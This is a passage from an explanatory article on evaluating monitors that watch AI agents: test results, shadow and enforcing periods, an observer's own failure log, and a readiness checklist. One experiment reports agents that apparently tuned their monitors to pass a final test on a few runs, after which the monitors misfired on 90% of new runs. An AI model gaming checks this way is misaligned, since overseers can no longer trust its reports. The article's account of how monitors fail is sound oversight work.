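| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55%, 0% | 18%, 2% | 9%, 3% |
| Adding and removing servers | 25 | 64%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 8%, 0% |
| AppWorld (daily report) | 28 | 89%, 0% | 61%, 14% | Not available |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0%, 10% | 0%, 68% | 25%, 0% |

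A correct check can miss a failure if the event it tests never happens. In the game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, and a program checked that touching a diver added one to the number on board. Researchers then made the divers swim away, and the submarine never touched one again. The check produced no result, so the program raised no alarm when rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero.

The general monitor was not a safe replacement. In AppWorld, it missed 61% of the failures because the changes affected formats and nested data that it didn't record. In Craftax, it caught all eight failures but also raised an alarm on 68% of unchanged days, which made it useless there. The agents' own checks also caught all eight, but raised alarms on only 10% of unchanged days.

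Testing the monitor only on unchanged runs would also have hidden a serious weakness. The monitor detected changes in the environment whether or not they did harm. In the first three tasks, it raised false alarms on at most 3% of unchanged runs, but it raised alarms on 52% to 69% of runs where the environment changed and the program still worked.

The general monitor had 20 reference runs that the agents' checks lacked, so the comparison doesn't show that a detector must be outside the agent to work well. When Cao and colleagues used the same runs to learn how often each check normally passed and failed, the miss rate in Seaquest fell from 52% to 15%. They tuned the resulting rule partly on the same data, but it also missed only 11% on new Seaquest programs.

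Telling the agent what the checks were for helped even more. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that only a failed check could call the agent back to repair its program. The share of failures that new Codex programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Many of the Seaquest failures now triggered a check for too much time passing without a rescue. Three open models given the same paragraph still missed 84% to 100% of AppWorld failures.

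Another experiment shows why the final test needs fresh cases. The researchers asked agents to write monitors with very broad coverage and to finish only when the monitors raised no alarms on normal runs. Each monitor passed its agent's last test, typically on six runs, but then raised an alarm on at least 90% of new, unchanged runs. That gap is too large to be bad luck, so the agents had probably adjusted the monitors to fit those few recorded runs.

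### Shadow mode and criteria set in advance

Shadow mode exposes an observer to ordinary cases that nobody thought to include in a test. On its first production run, Wu's observer misclassified repeated star ratings in about ten structured sources as filler. Wu fixed the rule the same day. The planned shadow period then ran for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July, without an alert.

The people who decide whether an observer is ready are often the people who built it, and they may see what they hope to see in the data. Wu therefore wrote down three conditions before reading the shadow results:

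- No recurring false alarm remained unfixed.
- The observer had caught at least one real failure, or the period had passed without an alert.
- Quiet days cost almost nothing in model calls.

Cao and colleagues' experience supports this precaution. They registered 120 predictions about their own experiments, and 36 failed.

A broken observer could meet all three of Wu's conditions by doing nothing. Wu accepts an observer that stays silent because it can only send alerts, and one setting can return it to shadow mode. Before an observer is allowed to block refunds, it should have to catch real or planted failures.

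Wu's observer met the conditions and began its enforcing period on 26 July, when its alerts were meant to count towards quality scores and notify a person. Wu had planned 14 days but counted only 12, because a rule excluded the first day and the computer was off for the last. There were no alerts, so live precision was 0/0. Wu reported it as undefined, as the analysis rules required, rather than claiming that there had been no mistakes. According to the abstract, those rules were fixed before the enforcing period began, but the main text dates them to 31 July, five days after it began and before anyone had analysed the data.

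The quiet period is just as uninformative about recall, because nobody found a failure of the kind the observer could have detected. By 5 October, another 56 days had passed without an alert. Earlier fixes may have made such failures rarer, so even a long period without alerts is hard to interpret.

A shadow period should therefore last until it contains enough failures, not for a set number of days. Suppose the invented shop handles 1,000 refunds a month and 2% end in false success. Six weeks would give about 30 failures. If the observer flagged 24 of them, its recall would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90%. To find or estimate the six misses, someone must also check the unflagged runs, with a read-back on all of them or on a random sample. If failures are too rare to wait for, the operator can plant some.

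The observer doesn't intervene in shadow mode, so shadow mode can't show how an agent responds to an intervention. The next step is a small live trial. For features that directly influence what users do, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria set beforehand. For mistakes the shop can reverse, the observer could intervene in a random half of the flagged runs and only record the rest. Comparing the halves would show how many failures the interventions repair and how many successes they spoil.

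### A log of the observer's own failures

Wu recorded ten silent failures by the observer itself, including the invented truncation. Three others show how varied they were:

- **The enforcing mode had no effect.** On the first day, the software added alerts to the list only after it had built the prompt for scoring. The report stated that alerts affected the score, but they could not have changed it. An audit found the fault that day.
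- **The observer twice accused a working mechanism.** It was checking a list meant to stop the system from analysing the same link twice. It first blamed the list for a repeat from before the list existed, and then for a bug that Wu had already fixed. A person reading the reports critically caught both mistakes.
- **The observer reversed the judge's confidence.** When the judge was 90% confident that a text was fine, the report showed 90% confidence in the accusation. An audit found this before it affected any data.

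The observer caught none of the ten in ordinary operation. People found them by reading its output, auditing its code, and testing the switch to enforcing mode before using it. That test showed that the program that launched the observer never loaded the setting for enforcing mode, so turning it on would have done nothing.

The log was incomplete too. Wu's first draft listed eight failures, and comparing it with the project's change history revealed two more. The eleventh, discovered in September, was that the observer had been reading only the last result when a source ran several times a day.

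Later audits examined what each check would report if the thing it verified had already failed. One program reported that an audit log was intact after someone had deleted all of it. An alert meant to fire when the language model became completely unavailable searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. Its test passed because the test supplied the phrase. A planted failure is useful evidence only if it starts in the real system and the resulting alert reaches the person who should receive it.

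All of this comes from one system, whose operators judged their own observer. The error rates don't transfer to other systems, but the testing methods are easy to reuse.

### A checklist

1. The incident list includes failures that the observer can't see, and someone who didn't build the observer has checked the labels.
2. The observer catches every visible incident in replay and lets its harmless counterpart pass.
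3. Disabling a rule lets the matching incident through.
4. The operator has tested new kinds of failure on cases that nobody used for tuning and reports those results separately.
5. Every error rate comes with the number of cases and a confidence interval, and the expected share of false alarms reflects how rare failures are in practice.
6. A failure planted in the live system produces the alert or block that it should.
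7. The operator wrote down the conditions for giving the observer authority, including what to do after a quiet period, before reading the shadow data.
8. Someone keeps a log of the observer's own failures and can return it to shadow mode quickly.

An observer that fails the third or sixth test shouldn't have authority over anything, because a lack of alerts from it isn't evidence that nothing went wrong. One that does badly only on new kinds of failure, as Wu's did, can still be used to catch known kinds, provided that people keep looking for new ones. Wu still sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the assistant's output as a user would.
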